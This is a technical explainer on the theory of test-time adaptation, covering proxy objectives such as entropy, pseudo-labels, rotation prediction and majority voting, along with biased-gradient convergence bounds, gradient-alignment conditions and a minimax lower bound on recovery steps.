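# Test-time adaptation with proxy objectives: what theory says about how many steps and samples it needs

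## How a deployed model learns from a substitute for its true objective

Test-time adaptation updates a trained machine-learning model's parameters while the model is in use, based on the inputs it receives. During training, developers have labels, which are the correct answers for the inputs, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the solution to a maths problem. They use the labels to compute the task loss (ℓ), the error they want to reduce, and change the parameters to lower it. Labels are usually unavailable after deployment, so a test-time method instead lowers a proxy loss (ψ), which can be computed without them. Its users hope that this also lowers the task loss.

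Research on test-time adaptation grew quickly from around 2020, at first mostly in image recognition, and has since spread to speech, robotics and language models. Theory has to explain how quickly the parameters converge after the data change and whether the model then performs well.

### Distribution shift and missing labels

Models are adapted at test time because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) defines this shift through the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and labels y, and classifies shifts by which part of that distribution changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. For example, fog changes how a pedestrian looks in a road image, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". In label shift,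 some classes become more common and others rarer, while each class looks the same as before. In conditional shift, the members of a class look different, but each class stays as common as before. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their labels change, as when new annotators apply different rules.

Most test-time methods target covariate shift. This is sensible because a method that receives only inputs gets information about a change in the inputs but none about a change in the labels alone.

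A deployed model rarely receives correct answers along with its inputs. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, give some typical cases: a vision system in a self-driving car, quality-control software in a factory with its own lighting, and a hospital system that has to read images from a scanner chosen after the system was built. Somebody could in principle label a few thousand of the new images and retrain, but the model has to keep answering in the meantime, as Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tent*. Whoever runs the model may also lack the original training data, because the supplier withheld them for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit. Language models can also lack both labelled examples and reliable automatic checkers in new or specialised domains, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels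 in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### One adaptation step

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, who bound the number of updates that adaptation needs, describe it as a loop. A batch of B inputs x₁, …, x_B arrives. The model makes its predictions with its current parameters θ. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the proxy loss on each input, averages the B gradients, and moves the parameters a short way against the average:

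θ ← θ − η · (1/B) Σᵢ ∇ψ(θ; xᵢ)

The gradient ∇ψ gives the rate at which ψ increases with each parameter, and the learning rate η scales the update. One pass through the loop is one adaptation step, and the updated model then processes the next batch. The update has the same form as mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, except that it does not include y.

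Methods differ in when they update the model and how much of it they change. *Tent* predicts on each batch before updating, so a batch benefits only the batches after it. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) updates on an image before predicting its class. *Tent* changes only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through it. These make up less than 1% of the parameters. When Wang and colleagues let *Tent* update every parameter, the result never improved on the unadapted model. The original parameters are a deployed system's only record of the training data, so changing all of them risks losing what the model learned.

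### Four proxies

The main design choice is what to use in place of ψ. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that, without labels, a method has to construct a surrogate objective that correlates with task performance. The four proxies below cover most of the field, and each relies on a different assumption about when that correlation holds.

**Prediction entropy.** A classifier turns an input into a list of probabilities, πⱼ for each class j. Entropy measures how spread out the list is:

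ψ(θ; x) = −Σⱼ πⱼ log πⱼ

An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms) and a 90–10 split has 0.33, so lowering entropy means raising confidence. Wang and colleagues chose entropy as the substitute objective after looking at corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and task loss. The weakness of entropy as an objective is that a 90–10 split in favour of the wrong class also scores 0.33.

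An objective that rewards confident predictions has a trivial solution for a single image, which is to put all the probability on the most likely class. The *Tent* method guards against this by optimising shared parameters over a whole batch, although a model can still collapse into giving the same answer for every input. Results on digits show that the outcome depends heavily on the model's initial accuracy. Adapting a model trained on photographed house numbers (the SVHN dataset) to handwritten digits (MNIST) reduced its error from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the data. In the opposite direction, adaptation raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A likely reason is that most of the model's initial predictions were wrong, so adaptation mostly made it more confident in wrong answers.

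**Pseudo-labels.** Here the algorithm takes the model's most probable class as if it were the truth, and trains on it with the usual classification loss:

ŷ = the class j with the largest πⱼ, ψ(θ; x) = −log π_ŷ

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) introduced pseudo-labelling for training with few labelled and many unlabelled examples. If examples of a class cluster together, a good boundary between classes runs through the sparse regions between clusters, and training on pseudo-labels moves the boundary into those regions. With 600 labelled MNIST digits, adding pseudo-labels for the unlabelled ones cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. However, Lee raised the weight of the pseudo-labels gradually and kept the 600 true labels in the loss throughout, whereas a deployed model has no true labels to anchor its training.

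Pseudo-labeling and entropy minimization are closely related. Rusak and colleagues describe both in terms of a teacher, which supplies labels, and a student, which learns from them. If the teacher supplies all its class probabilities π′ⱼ instead of a single class, the loss becomes −Σⱼ π′ⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ are the student's probabilities. If the teacher and student are always the same network, this loss is the entropy. Rusak and colleagues consider errors in the teacher's labels unavoidable under distribution shift, so they recommend a loss function designed to tolerate a certain share of wrong labels.

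**A self-supervised task.** Some questions about an input have answers that a program can generate for itself. Sun and colleagues turn each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have the network classify the angle:

ψ(θ; x) = −log(probability that the network gives to the angle actually used)

Unlike a pseudo-label, the rotation angle is certainly correct, but predicting it is a different task from naming the object, so the method needs a way to link the two. The network therefore has a shared lower part that extracts features, with one branch on top for naming the object and another for predicting the angle. Developers train both branches together before deployment, minimising the sum of the two losses. At test time only the rotation loss is available, and its gradient changes the shared part, which the object branch also uses. The method has to be planned before training, whereas entropy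 minimisation can start from an existing classifier.

How well test-time training works depends on whether rotation provides useful information about the object. On still frames taken from videos, it raised accuracy on dogs to 21.6%, from 15.5% for a network with the same joint training but no adaptation. Accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%, which Sun and colleagues attribute to rotation being a less meaningful task for airplanes.

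**Agreement with the majority.** A language model can answer the same question many times, with some randomness, and get different results. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the most frequent answer y\* as the label. Each sampled answer earns a reward of 1 if it equals y\* and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable, updates the parameters. Maximising the expected reward amounts to minimising

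ψ(θ; x) = 1 − π(y\* | x)

where π(y\* | x) is the probability that the model produces the majority answer and the algorithm holds y\* fixed during the update. In their main experiments they drew 64 answers to each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The case for voting is that wrong answers tend to scatter while right ones coincide, so the most common answer is right more often than a single draw. Where wrong answers coincide as well, the case fails. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection: on complex reasoning tasks the majority may reflect a systematic bias, and the correct answer need not be the most frequent one.

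### Where the updates lead

All four methods follow the gradient of ψ. If they converge, they converge to the proxy-optimal parameter θ\*, which minimises the expected proxy loss near the starting model. No step uses the parameter that minimises ℓ. Statistically, each method is an estimator of θ\*, and more data improve that estimate.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and a task loss of ½(θ − θ₀)², which reaches its minimum of zero at θ₀. The true gradient is θ − θ₀. Suppose the proxy gradient is 0.2(θ − θ₀) + 0.1, which is the true gradient scaled down, plus a small constant. The proxy gradient is zero at θ₀ − 0.5, so a model that fully optimizes the proxy ends with a task loss of ½ × 0.25 = 0.125.

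With a learning rate of 1 and no noise, each step shrinks the distance to θ₀ − 0.5 by a fifth. Starting from θ₀ + 2, the path looks like this:

| Steps | θ − θ₀ | Task loss above its minimum | Proxy loss above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.000 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.125 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.304 | 0.164 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.027 |
| 10 | −0.23 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| 20 | −0.47 | 0.111 | 0.000 |
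| 40 | −0.50 | 0.125 | 0.000 |

The proxy loss falls at every step. The task loss falls almost to zero over the first seven steps, then climbs to 0.125 and stays there. Someone with labels would have stopped at step seven, but without labels only the last column can be observed, and it shows no sign of the change. Some starting points also offer no good step at which to stop. From θ₀ − 2, the parameter approaches θ₀ − 0.5 from below, and the task loss never drops below 0.125. From θ₀, every step increases the task loss.

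Adaptation still helps in much of this example. A fall from 2 to 0.125 removes most of the damage from the shift, but adapting for longer will not remove the rest.

### Three sources of error

An adapted model can fall short because it has taken too few steps, its gradients are noisy, or its target is wrong. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to distinguish them.

The error from taking too few steps is the distance left to travel, and in the example each step multiplies it by 0.8.

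Gradient estimates are noisy because each batch is only a sample of the distribution. For B independent inputs, the variance of the average gradient is σ²/B, where σ² is the variance for a single input. Near the optimum, the average gradient over the whole distribution shrinks towards zero but the noise does not, so a method with a fixed learning rate keeps fluctuating around the optimum. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) presents the standard result that, with a fixed learning rate, theory guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. In the one-parameter example with σ = 1 and batches of 64, these fluctuations add about 0.022 to the expected task loss at a learning rate of 1. Cutting the learning rate to 0.1 reduces this to 0.002 but requires about eleven times as many steps.

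The wrong target contributes its 0.125 in either case. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove that this division holds well beyond one dimension. They suppose that an algorithm wants to minimise a loss but receives gradients with a bias, whose squared size is at most a fraction k of the squared true gradient plus a constant b². For a small enough learning rate, the expected distance of the loss from its minimum after T steps is at most

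(1 − ημ(1 − k))ᵀ × (initial distance) + ηLσ² / (2μ(1 − k)) + b² / (2μ(1 − k))

L limits how sharply the loss curves, and μ guarantees that the loss doesn't flatten out before its minimum. The first term is the error from too few steps, and it vanishes as T grows. The second is the error from noise, which a smaller η reduces. The third doesn't depend on T or η. In the example above, μ = L = 1 and the bias satisfies the condition with k = 0.8 and b² = 0.05. The third term is then 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, and the bound is exact.

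If b is zero, so that the bias is only ever a fraction of the true gradient, the formula has no floor and the algorithm just takes longer. The floor comes from the constant part of the bias, b. This result depends on the condition behind μ, and without that condition the outcome can be worse than a floor. Ajalloeian and Stich give the counterexample of a loss whose slope is never steeper than 1, with a bias of −2. To the right of the minimum, the biased gradient always points the wrong way, so the parameter drifts off without limit.

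### Steps and samples

Theoretical results on adaptation give the number of steps, but the resources needed in practice often depend on the number of samples. If every batch is new, a run of τ steps with batch size B uses τ × B inputs, so a hundred steps with batches of 64 use 6,400. An algorithm could also use those 6,400 inputs for 6,400 very noisy steps of one input each, or for ten steadier steps of 640. If one method recovers in fewer steps than another, the reason may therefore be only that it used larger batches. The number of samples also determines the waiting time. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second needs about two seconds to fill a batch of 64, and about three and a half minutes to fill a hundred of them. Those frames are also nearly identical to one another, so averaging over them removes less noise than averaging over independent images would.

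Multiplying steps by batch size gives the number of distinct inputs only if the algorithm uses each input once. In the standard version of their method, Sun and colleagues take ten steps on a single image, using randomly cropped and flipped copies of it as the batch. In the version for streams, they take one step per new image. *Tent*'s handwritten-digit experiment also reuses inputs. The MNIST test set holds 10,000 images, so one pass with batches of 128 takes 79 steps. Ten passes lowered the error from 10.0% to 8.2%, and a hundred passes lowered it to 6.5%, with no additional images. The number of steps was evidently a tighter limit there than the number of images. Repetition eventually stops helping, because a finite set of inputs has its own proxy optimum, which differs a little from that of the distribution it came from.

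### Upper bounds, lower bounds and minimax results

A theorem about how many steps adaptation needs can give an upper bound or a lower bound. An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm reaches the required accuracy within a certain number of steps on every problem in a stated class, though that algorithm or another may need fewer. A lower bound guarantees that, for any algorithm, the class contains at least one problem on which it needs at least a certain number of steps, though most problems in the class may be far easier.

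The minimax value, which is the worst-case performance of the algorithm whose worst case is best, lies between the upper and lower bounds. *Lecture 21* (Krishnamurthy, 2017), a set of course notes on the method, illustrates this with the estimation of an unknown average from n independent measurements, each with a variance of 1. Taking the mean of the measurements gives an expected squared error of 1/n, which is an upper bound. For the lower bound, suppose that the unknown average is either +1/√(4n) or −1/√(4n). With n = 100, that is +0.05 or −0.05. A hundred measurements determine the average only to within about 0.1, so no procedure can reliably tell which of the two values produced the data, and every procedure must sometimes be wrong by a good part of the gap between them. It follows that every estimator has a worst-case expected squared error of at least 1/(16n). The bounds differ by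 a factor of 16, but statisticians say they match because both shrink in proportion to 1/n. No other way of combining the measurements can therefore improve on the mean's worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

The same argument applies to adaptation. When two situations call for different parameters but yield nearly the same noisy proxy gradients, the number of batches an algorithm needs to distinguish them gives a lower bound on the number it needs to adapt. The bound applies only to algorithms that receive proxy gradients alone, so it does not cover a system that obtains even a few true labels. It also depends on how success is measured. Zhou and colleagues measure it against the task loss at θ\*, which they call the competitive target risk, rather than the lowest task loss that any parameter could reach. By that measure, a model at θ₀ − 0.5 in the one-parameter example has fully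 recovered, with an excess risk of zero.

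## One-step guarantees: when following the proxy lowers the task loss

In the one-parameter example, a step on the proxy loss reduced the task loss from some starting points and increased it from others. The difference comes from the directions of the two gradients. To compare directions, multiply the two vectors component by component and add up the results. This sum is their inner product, and it equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive if the angle is under 90 degrees, zero at a right angle and negative beyond that. Write q for the inner product of the proxy gradient and the task gradient:

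q = ⟨∇ψ(θ), ∇ℓ(θ)⟩

If q is positive, part of each adaptation step goes down the slope of the task loss.

### Why a small enough step helps

A step can start downhill and still end higher, because a long step may cross the valley and climb the other side. Smoothness limits this risk. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For one step on the proxy, it follows that

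ℓ(θ − η∇ψ) ≤ ℓ(θ) − ηq + ½Lη²‖∇ψ‖²

The term ηq is the reduction implied by the slope at θ, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. The reduction grows with η and the curvature term with η², so the reduction is larger when η is small. More exactly, the task loss falls for every learning rate between 0 and 2q/(L‖∇ψ‖²). The best guarantee comes from the middle of that range, where the fall is at least

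q²/(2L‖∇ψ‖²) = ‖∇ℓ‖² cos²(angle)/(2L)

At an angle of 60 degrees, the guaranteed fall is a quarter of what a step along the true gradient would achieve.

In the one-parameter example, L is 1 and u denotes θ − θ₀. At u = 2 the task gradient is 2 and the proxy gradient is 0.5, so q is 1 and any positive learning rate below 8 lowers the task loss. After seven steps u is 0.024 and the limit has dropped to 0.46, so the example's learning rate of 1 overshoots. Between u = −0.5 and u = 0, q is negative and every proxy step, however small, raises the task loss.

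Sun and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for one test input at a time. They assume that the task loss is L-smooth and convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. They also assume that neither gradient is longer than G. If the learning rate is c/(LG²) for some threshold c > 0, one step lowers the task loss on every input for which q > c. Their proof uses convexity to show that a step shorter than the ideal one still lowers the loss. The smoothness inequality already shows this, so the result also holds without convexity. This matters because the losses of neural networks are not convex.

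Computing q requires ∇ℓ, and therefore the true label, so nobody can check the condition in deployment. The guarantee also covers only one step, because both gradients change when the parameters do.

A small linear model from the same paper illustrates when q is positive. A matrix A turns the input x into features. One set of weights, v, uses the features to predict the label, and another set, w, uses them to predict a target that a program generated from x. With squared errors,

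q = e₁ · e₂ · ⟨v, w⟩ · ‖x‖²

where e₁ and e₂ are the amounts by which the main and the self-supervised predictions fall short. So q is positive if both predictions miss in the same direction and both sets of weights use the features in a similar way. Suppose that e₁ = 2, e₂ = 1, ⟨v, w⟩ = 0.5 and ‖x‖ = 1. A self-supervised step changes the main error from 2 to 2 − 0.5η. A learning rate of 4 removes the error completely, and any rate below 8 reduces it. Finding the 4, however, requires e₁, and so the label.

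### The gradient-correlation experiment

Sun and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real network, using 75 sets of test images that covered 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For each set, they computed the average inner product between the gradients of the classification loss and the rotation loss, taken over the shared feature extractor. The correlation between this average and the improvement in test error from test-time training was 0.93 when the model returned to its original parameters after each image, and 0.89 when it carried its updates forward to the next one.

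These correlations are strong, but severity may account for part of them. Heavier corruption tends to make errors larger, which lengthens the gradients and leaves more errors to remove. The inner product and the improvement could then rise together even if the angle between the gradients never changed. The experiment also had few cases where adaptation hurt accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the version that restarts for each image always beat the same network without adaptation, and the version that carries its updates forward was never more than 0.2 percentage points worse. The experiment therefore supports the link between larger inner products and larger gains better than the link between negative inner products and harm. Zhou and colleagues later found a benchmark setting with negative alignment in which adaptation reduced accuracy.

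### A condition for a whole neighbourhood

To guarantee anything about many steps, theorists need a condition that holds wherever the parameters may go. Zhou and colleagues assume that, at every θ within a distance r of the starting model,

⟨∇ψ(θ), ∇ℓ(θ)⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ(θ)‖² − ζ

Here α > 0 is the alignment strength and ζ ≥ 0 is the alignment bias. Both losses are averages over the test distribution, so the gradients may disagree on individual inputs.

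If ζ is zero, the proxy gradient's component in the direction of the task gradient is always at least α times as long as the task gradient. If ζ is positive, the inner product of the two gradients is guaranteed to be positive only where ‖∇ℓ‖² exceeds ζ/α. Where ‖∇ℓ‖² is smaller, usually near the minimum of the task loss, a step on the proxy may increase the task loss.

For the one-parameter example, take the neighbourhood |θ − θ₀| ≤ 1. The task gradient is u and the proxy gradient is 0.2u + 0.1, so the condition becomes

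0.2u² + 0.1u ≥ αu² − ζ

With α = 0.2, the squared terms cancel, leaving ζ ≥ −0.1u. The worst case is u = −1, so ζ must be at least 0.1. With α = 0.1, the requirement is ζ ≥ −0.1u² − 0.1u, and the right-hand side peaks at 0.025 when u = −0.5. The pairs (α, ζ) = (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.025) both correctly describe the same proxy. A proxy has no single value of α, because a smaller alignment strength α often allows a smaller bias ζ. The pair (0.1, 0.025) holds at any distance from θ₀, whereas with α = 0.2 the bias has to grow as the neighbourhood widens.

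### How far the proxy's optimum can be from the best task loss

Write R for the competitive risk, ℓ(θ\*), and ℓ_min for the lowest task loss in the neighbourhood of the starting model. R cannot be lower than ℓ_min. To limit how much higher it can be, Zhou and colleagues use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a constant μ > 0 such that

‖∇ℓ(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(ℓ(θ) − ℓ_min)

Under this condition, the loss is steep wherever it is well above its minimum. This rules out high plateaus and local minima that are not global, though the loss may still be non-convex. For the task loss ½u², both sides equal u² when μ = 1.

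The proof takes three lines. If θ\* lies inside the neighbourhood and not on its edge, the proxy gradient there is zero, and so is its inner product with ∇ℓ. The alignment condition then gives

0 ≥ α‖∇ℓ(θ\*)‖² − ζ, so ‖∇ℓ(θ\*)‖² ≤ ζ/α

and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition turns this limit on the slope into a limit on the loss:

R − ℓ_min ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ\*)‖²/(2μ) ≤ ζ/(2αμ)

In the example, θ\* is at u = −0.5, where the true gap is 0.125. The bound depends on which valid pair goes into it:

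| α | Smallest valid ζ for \|u\| ≤ 1 | Bound ζ/(2αμ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.167 |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.250 |

The pair with α = 0.1 gives the gap exactly. The obvious choice, α = 0.2, the factor multiplying the true gradient in the proxy, gives twice the gap.

Excess risk can be negative because R can be above ℓ_min. In the example, the excess risk is about −0.125 after seven steps, and the later rise in task loss still counts as full recovery. The bound also does not compare R with the starting model's task loss, which may already be lower.

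The requirement that θ\* lie inside the neighbourhood is restrictive when the proxy is entropy. Multiplying all of a classifier's final scores by 1.1 makes its predictions more confident, and so lowers their entropy, unless the scores are tied. If the adapted parameters can rescale the scores like this, the entropy gradient isn't zero at any useful model. The minimum over a neighbourhood then lies on its edge, where the first line of the proof fails.

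### Alignment strength depends on the scale of the proxy

Multiplying ψ by 5 makes the proxy gradient, and its inner product with the task gradient, five times as large. The alignment condition then holds with 5α and 5ζ in place of α and ζ, and the noise in each gradient grows from σ to 5σ. The ratio ζ/α doesn't change, and neither does R, because the proxy's minimum stays in the same place. If the algorithm also divides its learning rate by 5, every update is the same as before, so the fivefold increase in alignment strength brings no improvement.

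The smoothness inequality shows which quantity does affect speed. Averaging over B independent inputs gives a gradient whose expected squared length is ‖∇ψ‖² + σ²/B. With the best learning rate, the expected fall in task loss is then at least

q²/(2L(‖∇ψ‖² + σ²/B))

Take ζ = 0, so that q is at least α‖∇ℓ‖², and suppose that the noise is much larger than the gradient. The guaranteed fall is then roughly

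(α/σ)² × B‖∇ℓ‖⁴/(2L)

Doubling α at a fixed σ quadruples the progress per step, but doubling both leaves it unchanged. The step counts that Zhou and colleagues derive shrink in proportion to 1/α² when ζ is zero, so they assume a fixed σ. Because a larger α alone may only reflect different units for the loss, it is better to compare two proxies by α/σ for speed and ζ/α for the quality of the final solution.

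### Gradient descent with biased gradients

The biased-gradient theory of Ajalloeian and Stich leads to the same kind of condition. With ∇ψ − ∇ℓ as the bias, their limit on its size reads

‖∇ψ − ∇ℓ‖² ≤ k‖∇ℓ‖² + b², with k < 1

Multiplying out the left-hand side and dropping ‖∇ψ‖², which cannot be negative, gives

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ ½(1 − k)‖∇ℓ‖² − ½b²

This is the alignment condition with α = (1 − k)/2 and ζ = b²/2. In the one-parameter example, k = 0.8 and b² = 0.05 give α = 0.1 and ζ = 0.025, the pair with the exact bound. Substituting the formulas for α and ζ into ζ/(2αμ) gives b²/(2μ(1 − k)), the error floor from Ajalloeian and Stich's convergence result.

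The alignment condition is the more general of the two. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) analyses an inequality of the same form and proves that a limit on the bias implies it, but that the inequality does not always imply such a limit. For example, a proxy equal to three times the task loss has α = 3 and ζ = 0, and a smaller learning rate makes it equivalent to the task loss. Yet its bias is twice as long as the true gradient, so it breaks the limit on the bias once the gradient is large. The paper also adds a limit on the average squared size of the gradient estimate, because even a well-aligned update overshoots if it is too long.

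The error floor arises within a single step. If the noise has variance σ² and η is at most 1/L, Ajalloeian and Stich show that the expected change in task loss is at most

−½η(1 − k)‖∇ℓ‖² + ½ηb² + ½η²Lσ²

The first term is progress, which shrinks as the task loss flattens out, while the second is damage from the constant part of the bias, which does not shrink. Without noise, guaranteed progress ends when ‖∇ℓ‖² falls to b²/(1 − k). In the example, this happens 0.5 away from θ₀ on either side. To the right of θ₀, steps keep lowering the task loss past that point because the bias pushes in a useful direction, but a worst-case guarantee does not cover those steps.

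A better proof could not remove the floor, because Ajalloeian and Stich construct a bias that reaches it. Their bias has a fixed direction, and its squared length is everywhere the maximum allowed, k‖∇ℓ‖² + b². An algorithm stops where the true gradient and the bias cancel. There, ‖∇ℓ‖² = k‖∇ℓ‖² + b², so ‖∇ℓ‖² = b²/(1 − k), whatever the learning rate. Going lower would take a stronger assumption about the bias or information besides the biased gradients.

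If b is zero, there is no floor, and the number of steps grows by a factor of 1/(1 − k) without noise and 1/(1 − k)² when noise dominates. For k = 0.8, these factors are 5 and 25.

Ajalloeian and Stich tested this error floor on a least-squares problem with ten parameters. They added a constant of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradients, with and without random noise, at a fixed learning rate. A small bias affected the final error only without noise, because noise kept the error above the floor set by the bias. A large bias determined the final error by itself. For test-time adaptation, this suggests that an operator using small batches may not notice the error from a slightly misaligned proxy until they reduce the noise.

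### Learning a better-aligned proxy

If the floor depends on the proxy, one remedy is to train a better proxy while labels are still available. Developers can simulate an adaptation step during training, measure the task loss after it, and adjust the model to reduce that loss. For a small learning rate,

ℓ(θ − η∇ψ) ≈ ℓ(θ) − ηq

so training on the left-hand side rewards a larger inner product as well as a lower initial loss. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn.

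*MT3* (2021), an early example, trains an image classifier so that a self-supervised update at test time improves its classifications. *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that such training tends to align the two gradients if the learning rate is small. *Meta-TTT* (2024) applies the idea to an entropy-based loss, and *PointMAC* (2025) applies it to filling in missing parts of 3D scans, with training that also sets the relative weights of two auxiliary losses. All these methods learn the alignment from training data, so it may not hold on the shifted data, where adaptation needs it.

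Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) learn the self-supervised task itself in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*. In the inner loop of their method, MTTT, an image is divided into pieces and part of the network is updated to reconstruct each piece from an altered version. The alteration and the reconstruction both have trainable parameters. An outer training loop uses labels to tune these parameters so that classification improves after the inner updates. Only the inner loop runs at test time.

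On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, MTTT reached 74.6% accuracy when each image was cut into 196 patches. Linear attention, a way for a network to combine information from different pieces with little computation, reached 73.2%, and ordinary self-attention reached 76.5%. When the pieces were individual pixels, more than 50,000 per image, self-attention did not fit in memory. MTTT reached 61.9% with one inner step and 65.2% with four, compared with at most 53.7% for linear attention in a network of similar size. The four steps required no extra computation because each used a quarter of the pixels.

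These results show that a network can learn a proxy whose updates help, but not that the alignment holds under a distribution shift, since the training and test images came from the same collection. The type of inner model also mattered a lot. When Sun, Li and colleagues used a linear inner model, MTTT scored 50.0% on pixels, practically the same as linear attention, which is mathematically equivalent to it.

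Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025), in *CTA*, did test under shift. They train one network to classify images and a second to recognise when two altered images come from the same original. They then freeze the first and train the second to produce matching features, so that the frozen classifier can work from the second network's output. At test time, the recognition task updates the second network. The table gives average accuracy on images with the most severe level of corruption:

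| Test images | Without adaptation | Best earlier method | CTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 65.99% | 82.92% | 87.42% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 42.93% | 60.66% | 63.95% |
| TinyImageNet-C | 25.45% | 37.49% | 41.76% |

To separate the effect of alignment from that of the recognition task, Barbeau and colleagues left out the matching stage and trained a classifier directly on the second network's features. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after adaptation was then 82.94%, so matching the features accounts for about 4.5 percentage points. An earlier method remained better than the full method on all three kinds of noise in TinyImageNet-C.

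Barbeau and colleagues measured alignment through the features rather than gradient inner products, so their results support the theory only indirectly. In a conventional network with two branches, 20 rounds of adaptation increased the distance between the features and those the classifier had learned to use from 83.0 to 107.5. In CTA, the distance fell slightly, from 192.1 to 190.4. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose quickly over the first 20 rounds and stayed level after its peak, without the late deterioration seen in the one-parameter example.

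## The minimax lower bound: steps that no algorithm can avoid

A better-aligned proxy makes each step more useful, but gradient noise still limits how fast any method can adapt. Zhou and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of steps.

### Recovery complexity

The theorem concerns a model whose parameters suited its old data. The distribution shifts once and then stays the same. After t steps the excess risk is ℓ(θ_t) − R, where R is the competitive risk on the new data. The recovery complexity τ(ε, δ) is the smallest t for which

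P(ℓ(θ_u) − R > ε) ≤ δ for every u ≥ t

Here ε is the excess risk that an operator will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated probability of exceeding it. The condition must hold at every later step, so a model that dips below ε and then drifts back above it has not recovered. But the condition applies to each step separately, so with δ = 0.1, a recovered model may still exceed ε on an average of 100 of the next 1,000 steps.

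In the noiseless one-parameter example, a model that starts at θ₀ + 2 recovers to within ε = 0.1 after four steps. At that point, its task loss is 0.137 and R is 0.125.

### The proxy-gradient oracle

A proof about every algorithm must specify what information the algorithms receive. Zhou and colleagues use an oracle model, a framework that goes back to Nemirovski and Yudin's work on the difficulty of optimisation. At each step the algorithm chooses parameters θ, and the oracle returns the average proxy gradient at θ over a fresh batch of B inputs. The algorithm receives no labels, task losses or even inputs. It may process the gradients in any way, for instance by averaging them or by restarting from an earlier point, because the model limits only the number of gradients, not the amount of computation.

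*Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues, 2010) studies ordinary training in this framework, where the gradients are noisy but on average are gradients of the right loss. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as sharply as some parabola, the worst-case expected error after T steps is at least a constant times 1/T once T is large. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many steps. The bound for test-time adaptation has the same form when ζ = 0, except that weak alignment makes it larger.

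### The assumptions and the bound

The theorem assumes the following, with every condition on the losses restricted to a neighbourhood of the starting model:

- The proxy satisfies the alignment condition with strength α and bias ζ.
- The task loss is smooth and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. The proxy loss is smooth and strongly convex, so it has a single minimum.
- The proxy gradient for one input has a variance of at most σ² and a limited length. A small change in an input changes the losses and the proxy gradient only slightly.
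- The algorithm's parameters stay inside the neighbourhood.
- The dependence between inputs fades geometrically as the gap between them grows.
- The failure probability δ is below one half, and the theorem allows shifts up to a size s of at least 2√(ζ/α + 2ε) + 2√(ζ/α). The size of a shift is its Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.

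Every algorithm then has at least one problem in this class on which

τ ≥ σ²C_φ(1 − 2δ)² / [Bα²(√(ζ/α + 2ε) + √(ζ/α))²]

C_φ is the correlation factor, which equals 1 for independent inputs.

A lower bound is stronger when it holds under strict assumptions. This one shows that adaptation can be slow even when the proxy has a single minimum and well-behaved gradients. Entropy often violates these conditions, but the bound still applies to methods that must also handle less well-behaved proxies, because the same worst case is among the problems they must solve.

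### Two worlds that look alike

The proof is easiest to follow with a numerical example in which σ = 3, B = 16, α = 0.1, ε = 1, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0, and the inputs are independent.

Zhou and colleagues construct two possible worlds after the shift. The best parameter θ₀ is 0 in world A and D in world B. In both worlds the task loss is ½(θ − θ₀)² plus a constant, and the expected proxy gradient is α(θ − θ₀), so the proxy's optimum is also at θ₀. The model starts halfway between 0 and D, and the algorithm is not given the value of θ₀.

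The excess risk is at most 1 only if θ lies within √2, or about 1.41, of θ₀. If D is slightly more than 2.83, no θ is close enough to both 0 and D, so any parameter the algorithm returns fails in at least one world.

A successful algorithm must therefore in effect identify the world. An observer could guess A if the algorithm's final θ is within 1.41 of 0, and B otherwise. If the algorithm fails with probability at most 0.1 in each world, the guess is also wrong with probability at most 0.1 in each. Le Cam's two-point method is the name for turning an estimation problem into a choice between two possibilities in this way.

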